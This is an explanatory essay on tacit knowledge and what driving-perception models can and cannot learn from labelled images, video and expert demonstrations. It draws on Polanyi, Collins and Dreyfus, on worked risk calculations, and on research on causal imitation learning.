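# Tacit contextual knowledge and the limits of machine learning from images and video

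## What experts know without saying, and what a labelled image records

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Driving depends heavily on it. An experienced driver slows for one pedestrian but not for another, and she is usually right, but she can explain only part of her reason. Driverless cars need the same knowledge. Their developers train much of the software on images and video of traffic, and they pay people to attach short labels to a large share of that material, giving the answers the software should learn to produce. How much of the driver's knowledge the software learns despite the short labels, and whether engineers should write down the rest, are questions for philosophers and psychologists as much as for engineers.

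### Two scenes on one street

A man with his jacket hood up stands at the kerb, facing away from an approaching car. Further along, a small child stands in front of a pickup truck with its engine running. The truck's hood (bonnet) is higher than her head.

Labels for such scenes follow a fairly standard pattern. nuScenes, one of the most widely used public collections, contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes its labels, which give each object, twice per second of driving, one of 23 classes, a few attributes, a box, and an identity number that follows it from frame to frame. Seven numbers define the box: three for position, three for size and one for the direction it faces. The labels record the hooded man as an adult pedestrian, standing, at a certain position, with a track that lasts as long as he stays in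 view.

Scale AI's *A Gentle Introduction to nuScenes*, a guide from the firm that annotated the data, defines the "visibility" attribute as the fraction of an object's pixels that show up across the car's six cameras, so it doesn't indicate how much of the street the man can see. The direction of the box is a better clue to whether he has noticed the car, since a man who faces away is less likely to have done so, but detectors of the time recovered that direction poorly. In the results published with *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, a detector working from lidar (laser scans) misjudged which way pedestrians faced by 21 degrees on average. A detector working from camera images alone was off by 1.27 radians, or about 73 degrees, where blind guessing would give 90.

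The child's label loses more information. The summary sheet *data card nuScenes* counts 2,066 boxes in the class for children, against 208,240 for adults. But for the standard detection and tracking tasks, *nuScenes* merges similar classes, so that child, adult, construction worker and police officer all become "pedestrian", and it drops rare ones, including strollers and wheelchairs. The boxes still give the child's height and the truck's overall height, but not the height of the truck's hood, and no field in the label connects the truck's driver with the child.

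An experienced driver who comes upon the hooded man thinks, though perhaps not in words, that he may not have seen her. At the truck, she thinks that its driver cannot see the child. These thoughts about what other people can see change what she does. She moves out from the kerb and covers the brake for the man. She stops well short for the child, because the truck may pull forward and its driver has no reason to wait. The context of a scene consists of facts like these, which change what an object or event means for action.

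Some datasets record a little of this context. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* includes behaviour labels, such as whether a pedestrian is walking or looking, for 686 of its 2,786 pedestrians. A "looking" label would record something about the man at the kerb, but there is no such label for the truck's driver behind the windscreen.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

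The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that somebody has stated in words, numbers, rules or formulas.

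Knowing the rule behind a skill does not give someone the skill. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains that a cyclist who tips by an angle α at speed v stays upright by steering into the fall along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it does not keep anyone from falling off. Applying explicit knowledge also requires tacit knowledge. A learner who has memorised a driving manual without ever seeing a car must still match its words to the pedals and try things out. With practice, he thinks less about the text and relies on skill instead.

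According to Polanyi, people find it hard to tell what they know because they attend *from* many clues *to* the thing those clues add up to. The driver is attending to whether the man will step out. His hood, the set of his shoulders and the weight on his front foot all inform her judgment, but she doesn't look at any of them for its own sake. When the passenger asks, she may mention the hood without mentioning the foot.

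People can even acquire this kind of knowledge without ever having it in words. Polanyi cites an experiment, published around 1950, in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right moments, but when questioned they could not identify those syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years but, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. Machine-learning programs also learn from examples without a stated rule, which is one reason philosophers disagree about whether machines can acquire tacit knowledge.

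### Why the knowledge goes unsaid

Still, anybody can write down "a man in a hood may not see a car coming," so it is unclear in what sense this knowledge is tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins points out that dictionaries use "tacit" for what people do not say, whereas Polanyi used it for what they cannot say. Collins divides tacit knowledge according to what stops people from saying it.

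Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for ordinary reasons. People keep secrets, or they do not realise what the other person lacks, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The general fact about hoods is this kind of knowledge. An experienced driver who drafts an annotation guideline, the written instructions for assigning labels, may never mention hoods because it does not occur to her that anyone needs telling. Sometimes the expert does explain, but the other person misunderstands. One scientist whom Collins worked with knew that certain leads in a new type of laser had to be "short". He made them what he considered short, and his laser did not work. Among people who could build the laser, "short" meant eight inches or less. Annotators can misunderstand phrases such as "partly hidden" or "close to the road" in a guideline in the same way.

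Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. A driver who changes gear smoothly cannot describe what her foot and hand are doing. But the skill is much the same in every country, and engineers long ago removed the need for it with the automatic gearbox.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Collins gives examples from traffic. A cyclist at a busy junction has to make eye contact with drivers in a way that secures safe passage without inviting an unwanted response. In Italy, as Collins describes it, drivers expect the unexpected from one another and routinely cope with it, while in Britain or America a driver who disrupts the orderly flow provokes rage. Knowing whether the man at the kerb expects cars to stop for him takes the same sort of knowledge, and the answer may differ between countries.

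In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins says that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can do so for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He adds that this is not a prophecy. The social theorist Stephen Turner disputes the category of collective knowledge. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he objects that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another, which does not establish that knowledge belongs to a collective.

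Relational tacit knowledge matters more in practice for labelling. Any single piece of it can go into a guideline, but Collins argues that nobody can ever write down all of it at once. An engineer who adds a tick-box for hoods still has not covered umbrellas, or a bareheaded man arguing on the phone. The tick-box also does not record how likely a particular man is to step out, which the driver judges partly from clues she could not name.

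### How a model learns from pictures, actions and video

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network is a very long formula that turns those numbers into an output, with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) explain in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* that when the task is to find pedestrians, the output is the coordinates of a box and a probability for each class.

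Before training, the parameters are typically random and the output is worthless. Training then repeats one step a great many times. The program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label, and computes a single number, the loss, for how wrong the output was. For the class, a common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If it gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.70, the loss is 0.36; at 0.95 it is 0.05. Calculus shows which way to nudge each parameter to make the loss a little smaller, and the program nudges them all. Written out, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

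L(f_θ(x), y)

over all the examples, where x is an image, y its label, f_θ the network and L the loss. Engineers call this supervised learning.

The label y is the network's only guidance during training. Suppose one picture shows the hooded man and another shows a bareheaded man looking straight at the car. If both are labelled "pedestrian", training does not reward the network for working out which man has noticed the car. Some trace of the hood probably survives in the network's internal numbers, because hoods help to tell people from lamp posts, but nothing in this training connects that trace with what the man can see.

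Imitation learning replaces the label with the expert's action. The input is what the cameras recorded, and the target is what the driver did with the steering wheel, accelerator and brake at that moment. If drivers regularly slow down for people who face away with their hoods up, a network that does the same has a lower loss, so it learns the effect of the drivers' knowledge without anyone having to state it. Recordings of expert driving are fairly easy to get; for instance, expert drivers drove the nuScenes cars throughout. But a recording contains the braking and not the reason for it. The driver may have slowed because of the hood, or because she remembered a school around the corner.

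Developers can also train a network on unlabelled video. The network receives a few seconds of footage and predicts what follows, and the loss measures how far the prediction is from what the camera recorded next. Because no one has to annotate the footage, developers can use far more of it. The footage also shows how things turned out, which a bounding box does not. If hooded pedestrians step off the kerb without turning their heads more often than others do, a network that takes account of hoods will predict better.

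Several things limit what this adds. One man's step changes only a small patch of the picture, so it barely affects a loss that counts every pixel equally. The most instructive events are also rarely recorded. Wörmann and colleagues consider it infeasible to find a real dataset in which the recording car is about to hit another road user, and they suggest filling the gap with simulated scenes. Footage of a truck pulling forward into a child is just as hard to find. Even a network that predicts well needs a further procedure for choosing what to do.

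### Three places where knowledge goes missing

If a driverless car fails to slow for the hooded man, any of three different gaps could be the cause, and a bystander could not tell which.

The label may leave out knowledge that a person can get from the image. The picture shows the hood, and a viewer can work out that the man may not see the car, but the label has no place to record this. The viewer knows from experience that a hood narrows the field of view. The picture doesn't show that, so a model also has to learn it from somewhere.

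The knowledge may also be missing from the image, so that even the best viewer could not recover it. The man may have earphones in under the hood. A car coming from the other side of the truck has no view of the child. Dataset makers sometimes remove information on purpose. Fong and colleagues report that nuScenes blurs faces to protect privacy, and that its makers preferred to blur too much rather than too little, which can hide the pedestrian's eyes. Video can help, since earlier frames may show the child walking behind the truck, and an annotator who had watched them would know where she was. But nuScenes discards any box that contains no lidar or radar returns, on the grounds that the object is probably hidden or far away, so the dataset can lose the label for a hidden child whom a careful driver would worry about.

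Finally, the model may have the knowledge and not use it. Many driving systems work in stages, first perceiving the scene, then interpreting it, then planning a route and speed. If the perception stage passes on only a box, a class and a track, the later stages don't receive any information about the hood that its internal numbers may hold. A single large model can have a similar problem. It might correctly say that the truck's driver cannot see the child and still choose the same speed as on an empty street.

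Researchers can tell these cases apart by experiment. They can show an experienced driver only the boxes and classes, ask whether the man has noticed the car, and then show her the picture. If she can answer only after seeing the picture, the knowledge was missing from the label. If she cannot answer even from the full video, the cameras most likely never captured it. To test for knowledge that a model has but does not use, researchers can question the model or examine its internal numbers and compare the result with how it drives. The cases also need different repairs. A better guideline can add the man's hood to the label, but it cannot help with a child whom no camera has recorded. To account for her, the car needs another viewpoint or a calculation of what the truck blocks from sight.

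## Arguments about whether machines can acquire tacit knowledge

Decades before engineers trained networks on traffic video, philosophers argued that computers could not master skills like driving. They were thinking of programs whose rules people write by hand. Much of the later dispute is about whether their arguments also apply to programs that learn from examples.

### Rules and the situations they apply to

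Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, made the best-known case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Artificial intelligence researchers at the time assumed that rules could describe all orderly human behaviour, and that a computer could reproduce it by following those rules. Dreyfus rejected both assumptions. Like Polanyi, he used the example of a cyclist, whose riding can be described by a formula that doesn't explain how the cyclist does it.

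Dreyfus's main argument, which he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, concerns how people apply rules. Suppose a programmer writes, "Slow down for a pedestrian who has not noticed the car." The program needs a way to recognise such pedestrians, so the programmer adds that people who face away have usually not noticed. But a man who faces away may be watching the car's reflection in a shop window, so the new rule needs another rule about when to apply it, and so on endlessly. People avoid this problem because at some point the situation makes it evident what a rule means. Dreyfus argued that a computer is not in a situation, so its chain of rules can end only in data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card or the dots of a television picture. He doubted that anyone could break the human world down into such data, though he conceded that a full refutation would have to prove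 this impossible.

Dreyfus also pointed to odd cases such as "The idea is in the pen," which listeners understand at once in a conversation about promising authors. A program with rules about which objects fit into playpens and fountain pens would have to reject the sentence or guess. Its programmers could try to supply every rule beforehand, including rules for breaking the rules, which Dreyfus thought hopeless. The program could instead revise its rules after it failed and somebody gave it the right answer, but then it would always lag behind people.

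A trained network starts from the pixels of a camera image, as Dreyfus thought a computer must. But no programmer writes the rules that lead from the pixels to the judgment, so there is no list to finish. The surroundings of the man at the kerb affect the network's output in the same way as the man himself does. Language models now easily explain "The idea is in the pen", though nobody gave them a rule for it. The argument from endless rules therefore counts heavily against writing down a driver's whole skill, but much less against training a network to acquire it.

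The remark about failing first has held up better. A network learns by failing and being revised many times. For common situations, this happens before the car is driven. If a situation is rare in the recordings, the network may first fail at it in traffic, unless what it learned from more common ones happens to apply.

Dreyfus thought rules had some use. He and his brother Stuart later described five steps in learning a skill, and the introduction to *Interview with Hubert Dreyfus* (1996) notes that on their account a beginner may need rules and instructions.

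### Knowledge that takes a society

Collins expects machines to acquire bodily skills but doubts that they can acquire collective knowledge. Charles Lowney, a philosopher who works on Polanyi, summarises the argument in *The Rise of the Machine* (2026). A computer can only transform what Collins calls strings, meaning physical patterns such as text or code. Nobody can yet put knowledge of what is socially appropriate into a string, so a computer does not have that knowledge, even when its output looks right.

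One of Collins's examples is spelling. To tell that a writer has misspelled a word on purpose, a reader has to understand what the writer is trying to do. Collins admits that a programmer can add a few lines of code to allow for such cases. Lowney comments that the programmer needed social knowledge to write those lines, so the patch doesn't show that the computer could have managed without that knowledge.

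According to Lowney, Collins also argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because that too takes social knowledge. Driverless cars now do this. Driving in traffic may need less collective knowledge than Collins supposed, and the cars' software may also have acquired some of that knowledge second-hand. Recordings of Italian traffic, for example, contain many instances of drivers making room for one another, and a network can learn this pattern without being part of Italian society.

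Living in a society also keeps a person's knowledge up to date, which recordings don't do. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, they may start stepping out in front of them, and last year's video will then be misleading about what a person at the kerb intends. Developers can collect new video, but they have to notice that they need it. This point is weaker than the one Collins wanted to make, but easier to defend. He has also said that he would change his mind if a machine showed common sense on every subject in a rigorous Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person.

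### Polanyi's paradox and the way around it

The economist David Autor named Polanyi's observation and applied it to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that engineers cannot program a computer to perform a task that nobody explicitly understands. People understand many tasks only tacitly, such as breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl or recognising a bird from a glimpse. Those tasks therefore stay with people, while computers take over work that follows exact procedures, such as bookkeeping. Autor used this to help explain why sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, while employment grew in both better-paid and worse-paid work.

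Autor described two ways engineers deal with the paradox. One, which he called environmental control, is to simplify the surroundings until the task no longer takes judgment. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but replacing a broken windscreen still takes a technician. A fence between pavement and road would work similarly for the man in the hood, since nobody would have to judge whether he had seen the car. The other way is machine learning, which Autor called an "end-run" around the paradox because the machine infers from human examples the rules that people apply but cannot state.

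The standard reply to the argument that tacit knowledge limits machines is that people can follow a rule they cannot state, and a machine can be trained on the record of what they do without being given the rule. On this view, Polanyi's paradox is an obstacle to programming machines but does not prevent them from learning.

The reply is a good one, but it assumes that the recording contains the clues the person used, that there are enough examples, and that the record comes from the person's own judgment. The last assumption is easy to overlook with labels. Annotators who follow a guideline record the distinctions that its author could put into words. A network trained on their labels learns those distinctions, so the paradox returns, because somebody had to state the rule. A log of when drivers braked avoids this problem. So does asking a thousand people whether the man is about to step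 out, and recording their answers without telling them how to decide.

### Learning what people could have said

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks his field took this reply too far. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he describes a reversal that he calls "Polanyi's revenge". Early researchers gave computers explicit knowledge and made little progress on tasks such as recognising faces, for which people have no explicit theory. Learning from data solved those tasks, but researchers then began to use it for everything, including tasks for which people have a theory and would gladly share it.

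Kambhampati points to a paper on learning to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple and known. He has also heard of companies that turn their written operating procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on finding out by watching. He argues that this approach is slow and leaves people with systems they can neither advise nor understand.

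People can state much of the knowledge that driving requires. Legislators wrote the traffic code, and simple geometry gives the patch of ground that a truck's hood hides from its driver. Making a network work out either of them from video seems wasteful. Another of Kambhampati's examples, a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma (a skin cancer), is less clear-cut. The system made errors when harmless moles had surgical ink marks next to them. Any dermatologist could have explained that the ink means nothing, but someone would have had to think of mentioning it. People often don't mention such things, which is what Collins means by relational tacit knowledge, and this limits how much a system can gain from accepting advice.

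Kambhampati concedes that nobody has found a fully principled way to combine learning with explicit knowledge. Language models have since made it much easier to tell a machine something, because they take instructions in ordinary sentences. Researchers have to test experimentally whether a model then acts on what it has been told.

### Whether driverless cars refute Polanyi

If a computer can drive, it may seem that driving was never tacit knowledge. Collins reasons this way about bodily skills. He holds that engineers who build a machine that rides a bicycle have made the skill explicit, since they can take the machine apart and state how each part contributes.

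Lowney disagrees that driverless cars are evidence against Polanyi, and considers them a working example of what Polanyi described. Polanyi's claim was about how people get from clues to a meaning, and Lowney finds the same structure in neural networks. He illustrates it with a portrait of the journalist Ida B. Wells that an artist composed from many small photographs. A viewer who examines the photographs one by one loses sight of the face. In a network, the inputs correspond to the photographs and the output to the face. Layers of intermediate numbers connect them, and programmers cannot say what most of these numbers contribute. A network that drives has therefore acquired a skill that nobody has put into words.

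An obvious objection is that the network runs on an ordinary computer, so an engineer could print out every step as simple arithmetic. Lowney answers that a complete description at a lower level can still leave out what matters at a higher one. In his example, a full physical description of a steam engine would not show whether the engine was working or broken, because physics does not describe what an engine is for.

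Lowney and Collins mean different things by "explicit", and both meanings matter for driving. With the print-out, engineers can copy the skill into ten thousand cars, which no driving instructor can do. But they cannot tell from it why a car slowed down, or whether the car takes any account of hoods. Lowney's defence of Polanyi also gives up an argument against self-driving cars, because if a machine can have tacit knowledge, driving's dependence on such knowledge no longer implies that machines can't drive. He agrees with Collins that computers do not yet do what people do with collective knowledge, but he does not claim that they never will.

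### What leaves no record

Mary Shaw, who studies software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the text of a keynote lecture, that a language model can only take in what somebody has recorded. This limit does not depend on what tacit knowledge is. Much of what guides experts is barely recorded, so the model learns from what she calls the "digital shadows" of the world, and its results will lack whatever the records leave out.

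She illustrates the point with an old puzzle about an object whose shadow is square from the front, triangular from the side and round from above. A solid block and a folding paper cup can both cast those shadows, so even someone who has all three can't tell whether the object can hold water.

Her best example comes from a chemical plant she once visited. The company had just built a central control room that showed data from the whole site, but this gave it less control than it had expected. Experienced operators used to notice trouble as they walked around, from a new smell, a changed sound or a whiff of oil. In the control room they had more data but fewer of the clues they relied on.

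It is hard to dispute that a model cannot learn from what no record reflects, but how much is missing depends on the kind of record. Shaw writes about software, where the reasons for a design often exist only in the designers' heads. Driving leaves a fuller record, because cameras capture much of what the driver saw and the car logs how the driver responded. Another sensor can sometimes fill the gap. The chemical company, for example, could have installed microphones, and a car can carry them too.

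Shaw also describes a case where people wrote their knowledge down but others misunderstood it. The instructions for a program controlling a chemical reactor were to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers thought they meant the settings in the software, such as the position of a valve. When a fault occurred just after the program had opened the catalyst valve, the program left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

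### Measuring what written criteria miss

For a long time, people argued about this without measuring how much of human judgment written rules fail to capture. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it for judgments about texts. The group, based mainly at Stanford University, gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments about them, and set 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments came from decisions people had already made in everyday settings, such as accepting a paper, merging a change to a program, giving a story a prize or voting for a joke. The team did not ask anyone for new ratings.

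The team divides the preference P for a text X into four parts:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is the part that a computer program can check, such as whether a code change passes its tests. A is the further part that people can put into words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. T is shared preference that neither programs nor written criteria capture, and ε is noise and personal taste.

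To estimate the parts, Spangher and colleagues compared three models on each task. One received only the results of programs. Another also received scores on written criteria, which a language model assigned after reading the text. A third, the full model, trained directly on the texts and the judgments. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus that of the model with written criteria, and the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

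(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

On a Reddit forum where people write stories to a prompt, the criteria scored 0.665 in predicting votes and the full model scored 0.792. Chance would score 0.5, so the criteria account for 57 percent of the full model's improvement over chance (0.165/0.292). The other 43 percent comes from preferences that the full model learned from the votes and the criteria missed.

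Written criteria did better in most fields. They captured at least 85 percent of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. On individual tasks, they missed between 8 and 26 percent in mathematics and between 8 and 28 percent in coding, where developers often assume that a program can check everything that matters. Criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85 percent of the predictable preference in votes on jokes, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be hard to describe. Programs could check little of that preference.

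The gap also depended on who was judging, and was smallest where editors or juries picked a few winners and largest where crowds voted. Across 28 tasks, it tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). This roughly fits Collins's claim that some knowledge belongs to groups, though the correlation is moderate and crowds differ from juries in other ways.

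A sceptic will suspect that the researchers simply failed to think of the right criteria. They had drawn on more than 53,000 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and had used several automatic methods to propose more. To estimate what they had still missed, they borrowed a technique from ecology called capture-recapture. If nearly every animal in the latest catch belongs to a species already on the list, few species can be left to find. Here the catch is a round of proposed criteria. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the latest round, and μ the fraction of its proposals that nobody had made before. The criteria still unfound should then add at most about

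G × μ / (1 − μ).

Suppose that the latest round added 0.004 and that one proposal in five was new. The estimate is then 0.004 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.001. This assumes that more valuable criteria tend to be found earlier, so the researchers also calculated how much a single late discovery would have to add to close the gap by itself. When they cut their searches short at 30 points and compared the estimate with what the next rounds added, it held every time. In the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668.

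The full model might also have done well for bad reasons, such as picking up clues to the time of day a story was posted. Spangher and colleagues looked for such clues and corrected for them. In the story task, this lowered the full model's score from 0.79 towards 0.73, roughly halving the gap. Better wording of the criteria and stronger language models as judges also failed to close it.

The difference has practical effects. When the two models chose different papers from the same group as the most likely to be cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. For accepted answers on a mathematics website, the ratio was only 1.4.

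The study is limited as evidence about driving. All of its data are text, so it contains no direct evidence about images or video, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations and call what remains a gap. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might have supplied some that the search missed.

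Even so, the results give quantitative support to the reply to Polanyi's paradox that some knowledge that resists writing down can still be learned from many recorded judgments. They also give some support to Kambhampati, since in most of the fields the written criteria captured most of what was predictable. In driving, an annotation guideline corresponds to the written criteria, and the recorded reactions of many drivers correspond to the votes. If the pattern carries over, a good guideline would capture much of what drivers know about the man in the hood, and a network trained on their reactions would learn something more. The comparison could fail because a driver may brake in response to something the camera never recorded, whereas a reader who votes on a story sees the same words as the model.

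## What data cannot determine when context is hidden

Hidden context is information that influenced the expert or the outcome but that the model does not receive. How much a model can learn without it is partly a mathematical question, and in some cases more data does not change the answer.

### A model that lacks a fact learns an average

Suppose a model has to predict y, whether a car and a pedestrian come into conflict, meaning that one of them has to brake or jump aside. It receives x, which here is the pedestrian's box, class and track. The risk also depends on u, whether he is wearing a hood, and the model does not receive u. Even with unlimited data, the best prediction it can learn is

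P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u|x).

P(y|x) means the probability of y given x. The formula weights the risk for each value of u by how often that value occurs with x, then adds up the results.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 encounters with pedestrians at the kerb involve someone wearing a hood. The risk of conflict is 10 percent with a hood and 1 percent without, so about 10 of the hooded encounters and 9 of the other 900 end in conflict. A model without the hood as an input predicts a risk of 19 in 1,000, or 1.9 percent, for every encounter. If the car's rule is to slow down when the predicted risk exceeds 5 percent, it never slows down. With the hood as an input, it would slow down in only the 100 hooded encounters.

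The 1.9 percent prediction is correct as an average, so comparing predicted with actual conflicts would show no error, and data from another million encounters would only confirm the figure.

Sometimes x contains a clue to u. If half of all pedestrians wear hoods when it rains, the average risk on a rainy street is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 percent. A model given the weather as input will make the car slow for everyone in the rain, including people without hoods. Weather works as a proxy for the hood only as long as rain and hoods occur together as often as they did in the training data.

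### Caution that removes its own evidence

These numbers apply only if drivers treat everyone alike, but real recordings come from drivers who know about hoods. Suppose they slow down for every hooded pedestrian, and that slowing cuts the risk to 1 percent. Then 1 of the 100 hooded encounters in the log ends in conflict, and 9 of the other 900. The risk is 1 percent in both groups, so even a model that has the hood as an input will learn from these outcomes that hoods make no difference. A car that relied on this model would not slow down for hooded pedestrians, and the risk to them would go back up to 10 percent.

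*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a medical example of the same problem, in which a model predicted low risk for patients with asthma. These patients had done well because hospitals had treated them intensively. If doctors had trusted the prediction and treated them as outpatients, many would probably have done worse than predicted.

A model can still look accurate while it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours, who have shorter lives on average. Doctors who follow the model stop treating these patients, even though they are the ones who would have benefited from treatment, and the patients then die early, as predicted.

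Recording whether the driver slowed down helps only if some drivers did not. In the invented log, every driver slowed for every hood, so it contains no evidence about what happens when a driver does not. The log fits equally well whether hoods are dangerous and drivers compensate by slowing down, or hoods are harmless and drivers slow down unnecessarily. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, a proposal for AI agents that learn from watching professionals, acknowledge the general difficulty that many models of the world are consistent with any finite set of observations.

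A real log would include a few drivers who kept their speed, but some of them may have had a good reason, such as a nod from the man. Those encounters were safer than usual, so a risk estimated from them would be too low.

### What rarity costs

Even without these complications, rare situations take a lot of data. To estimate a risk p to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, the usual formula for the number of encounters is

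n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

Estimating a risk of 10 percent to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865, encounters with hooded pedestrians. The car must encounter 8,650 pedestrians to reach that number if one in ten wears a hood, and 8.65 million if the relevant situation occurs once in 10,000 encounters.

Common conditions can combine into very rare situations. If hoods, dusk, phone calls and parked trucks each occur independently in one encounter in ten, all four occur together in one encounter in 10,000. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making driverless cars safe to the combination of rare dangerous events and the huge number of ways a scene can vary.

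The figure of 8.65 million is too pessimistic in some respects. A rough estimate, with a margin of 5 points, needs only 139 examples. A model also doesn't have to learn each combination separately. If a hood raises the risk by about the same factor at dusk as at noon, the model can apply at dusk what it learned at noon. But somebody has to assume that the factor is about the same, because there are too few examples of the rare combination to check.

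### Copying a driver who knows more

Because the drivers slowed down for hooded people and not for others, the danger of hoods is missing from the recorded outcomes but still shows in the drivers' actions. Imitation learning copies those actions, so it can recover what a risk model would miss, as long as the network can detect the hood.

If the network cannot detect hoods, the averaging formula applies to actions too. The drivers slowed in 100 of 1,000 encounters, so the network learns to slow 10 percent of the time, regardless of who is at the kerb. It slows as often as the drivers did, but for only 10 of the 100 hooded pedestrians. The expected number of conflicts is about 18 per 1,000 encounters, compared with 10 for the human drivers.

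Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020), worked out when copying succeeds despite such gaps. In their example, drones film motorways and record the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always chooses the action that suits both the tail light and the traffic, and so scores 1 every time. To anyone who cannot see the light, her choices look random, with even odds of 0 or 1. A program that copies this pattern perfectly also chooses at random, and scores 0.5 on average.

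Their general result uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. One deletes the arrows that lead out of the driver's action. Imitation is possible if the imitator can observe a set of quantities that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for someone who knows only the diagram.

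The tail light fails the test because it influences both the driver's action and the outcome. The hood also fails if the network receives only boxes. A song on the radio that makes the driver slow down is hidden from the network too, but it is harmless because it affects what happens in the street only by making her slow down. The network can therefore get results as good as hers by copying how often she slows.

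The recorded probabilities sometimes make it possible to match the expert even when the diagram alone does not. In one of the paper's examples, the expert succeeds 82 percent of the time, and one can calculate from the data that a program would succeed just as often by always taking the same action instead of copying her choices.

### More information and worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a network more inputs can make it perform worse. The paper describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees only the road. The first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives the car itself, nobody else presses the brake,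 so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop. The second network has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

The first network's input is complete, but the network treats an effect of braking as its cause. Developers do not see this error when they test the network on further recordings, because the light still comes on with the brake in those recordings.

The same thing happens without a dashboard light if the network's input includes its own recent past. Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can predict their actions well by repeating the last one, even though it would drive badly that way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent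 path predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not, but had about twice as many collisions when driving (6.49 against 3.38).

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues treat each input as either a cause of the expert's action or a nuisance. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and they train one network that can act on any of them. They find the right combination by running the network with several and comparing the scores, or by asking the expert what she would do in the situations where the combinations lead to the most different actions. On two simple control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough. Asking the expert did not work on the video games they tried, and trial runs are hard to justify with a real car near real pedestrians.

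Hidden context makes this kind of confusion more likely, because the network learns to rely on stand-ins for the missing information. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) had a simulated four-legged robot learn to cross two mazes from an expert that knew which way it was facing. The imitators instead received a compass reading distorted by a hidden wind. As long as the wind blew as it had in the demonstrations, methods that used the compass did about as well as methods that ignored it. When the wind changed, all four methods that used the compass fell to a success rate of zero in both mazes. On the medium maze, the best method that ignored the compass reached 91 percent, slightly above the expert's 88.

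Tests under the training conditions could not have revealed the problem. The researchers also needed the causal diagram to know which input to ignore, and they had it because they built the simulation. Nobody has a complete causal diagram of a street, but engineers know parts of it, for example that a dashboard light does not cause braking. They can supply this explicit knowledge by hand.

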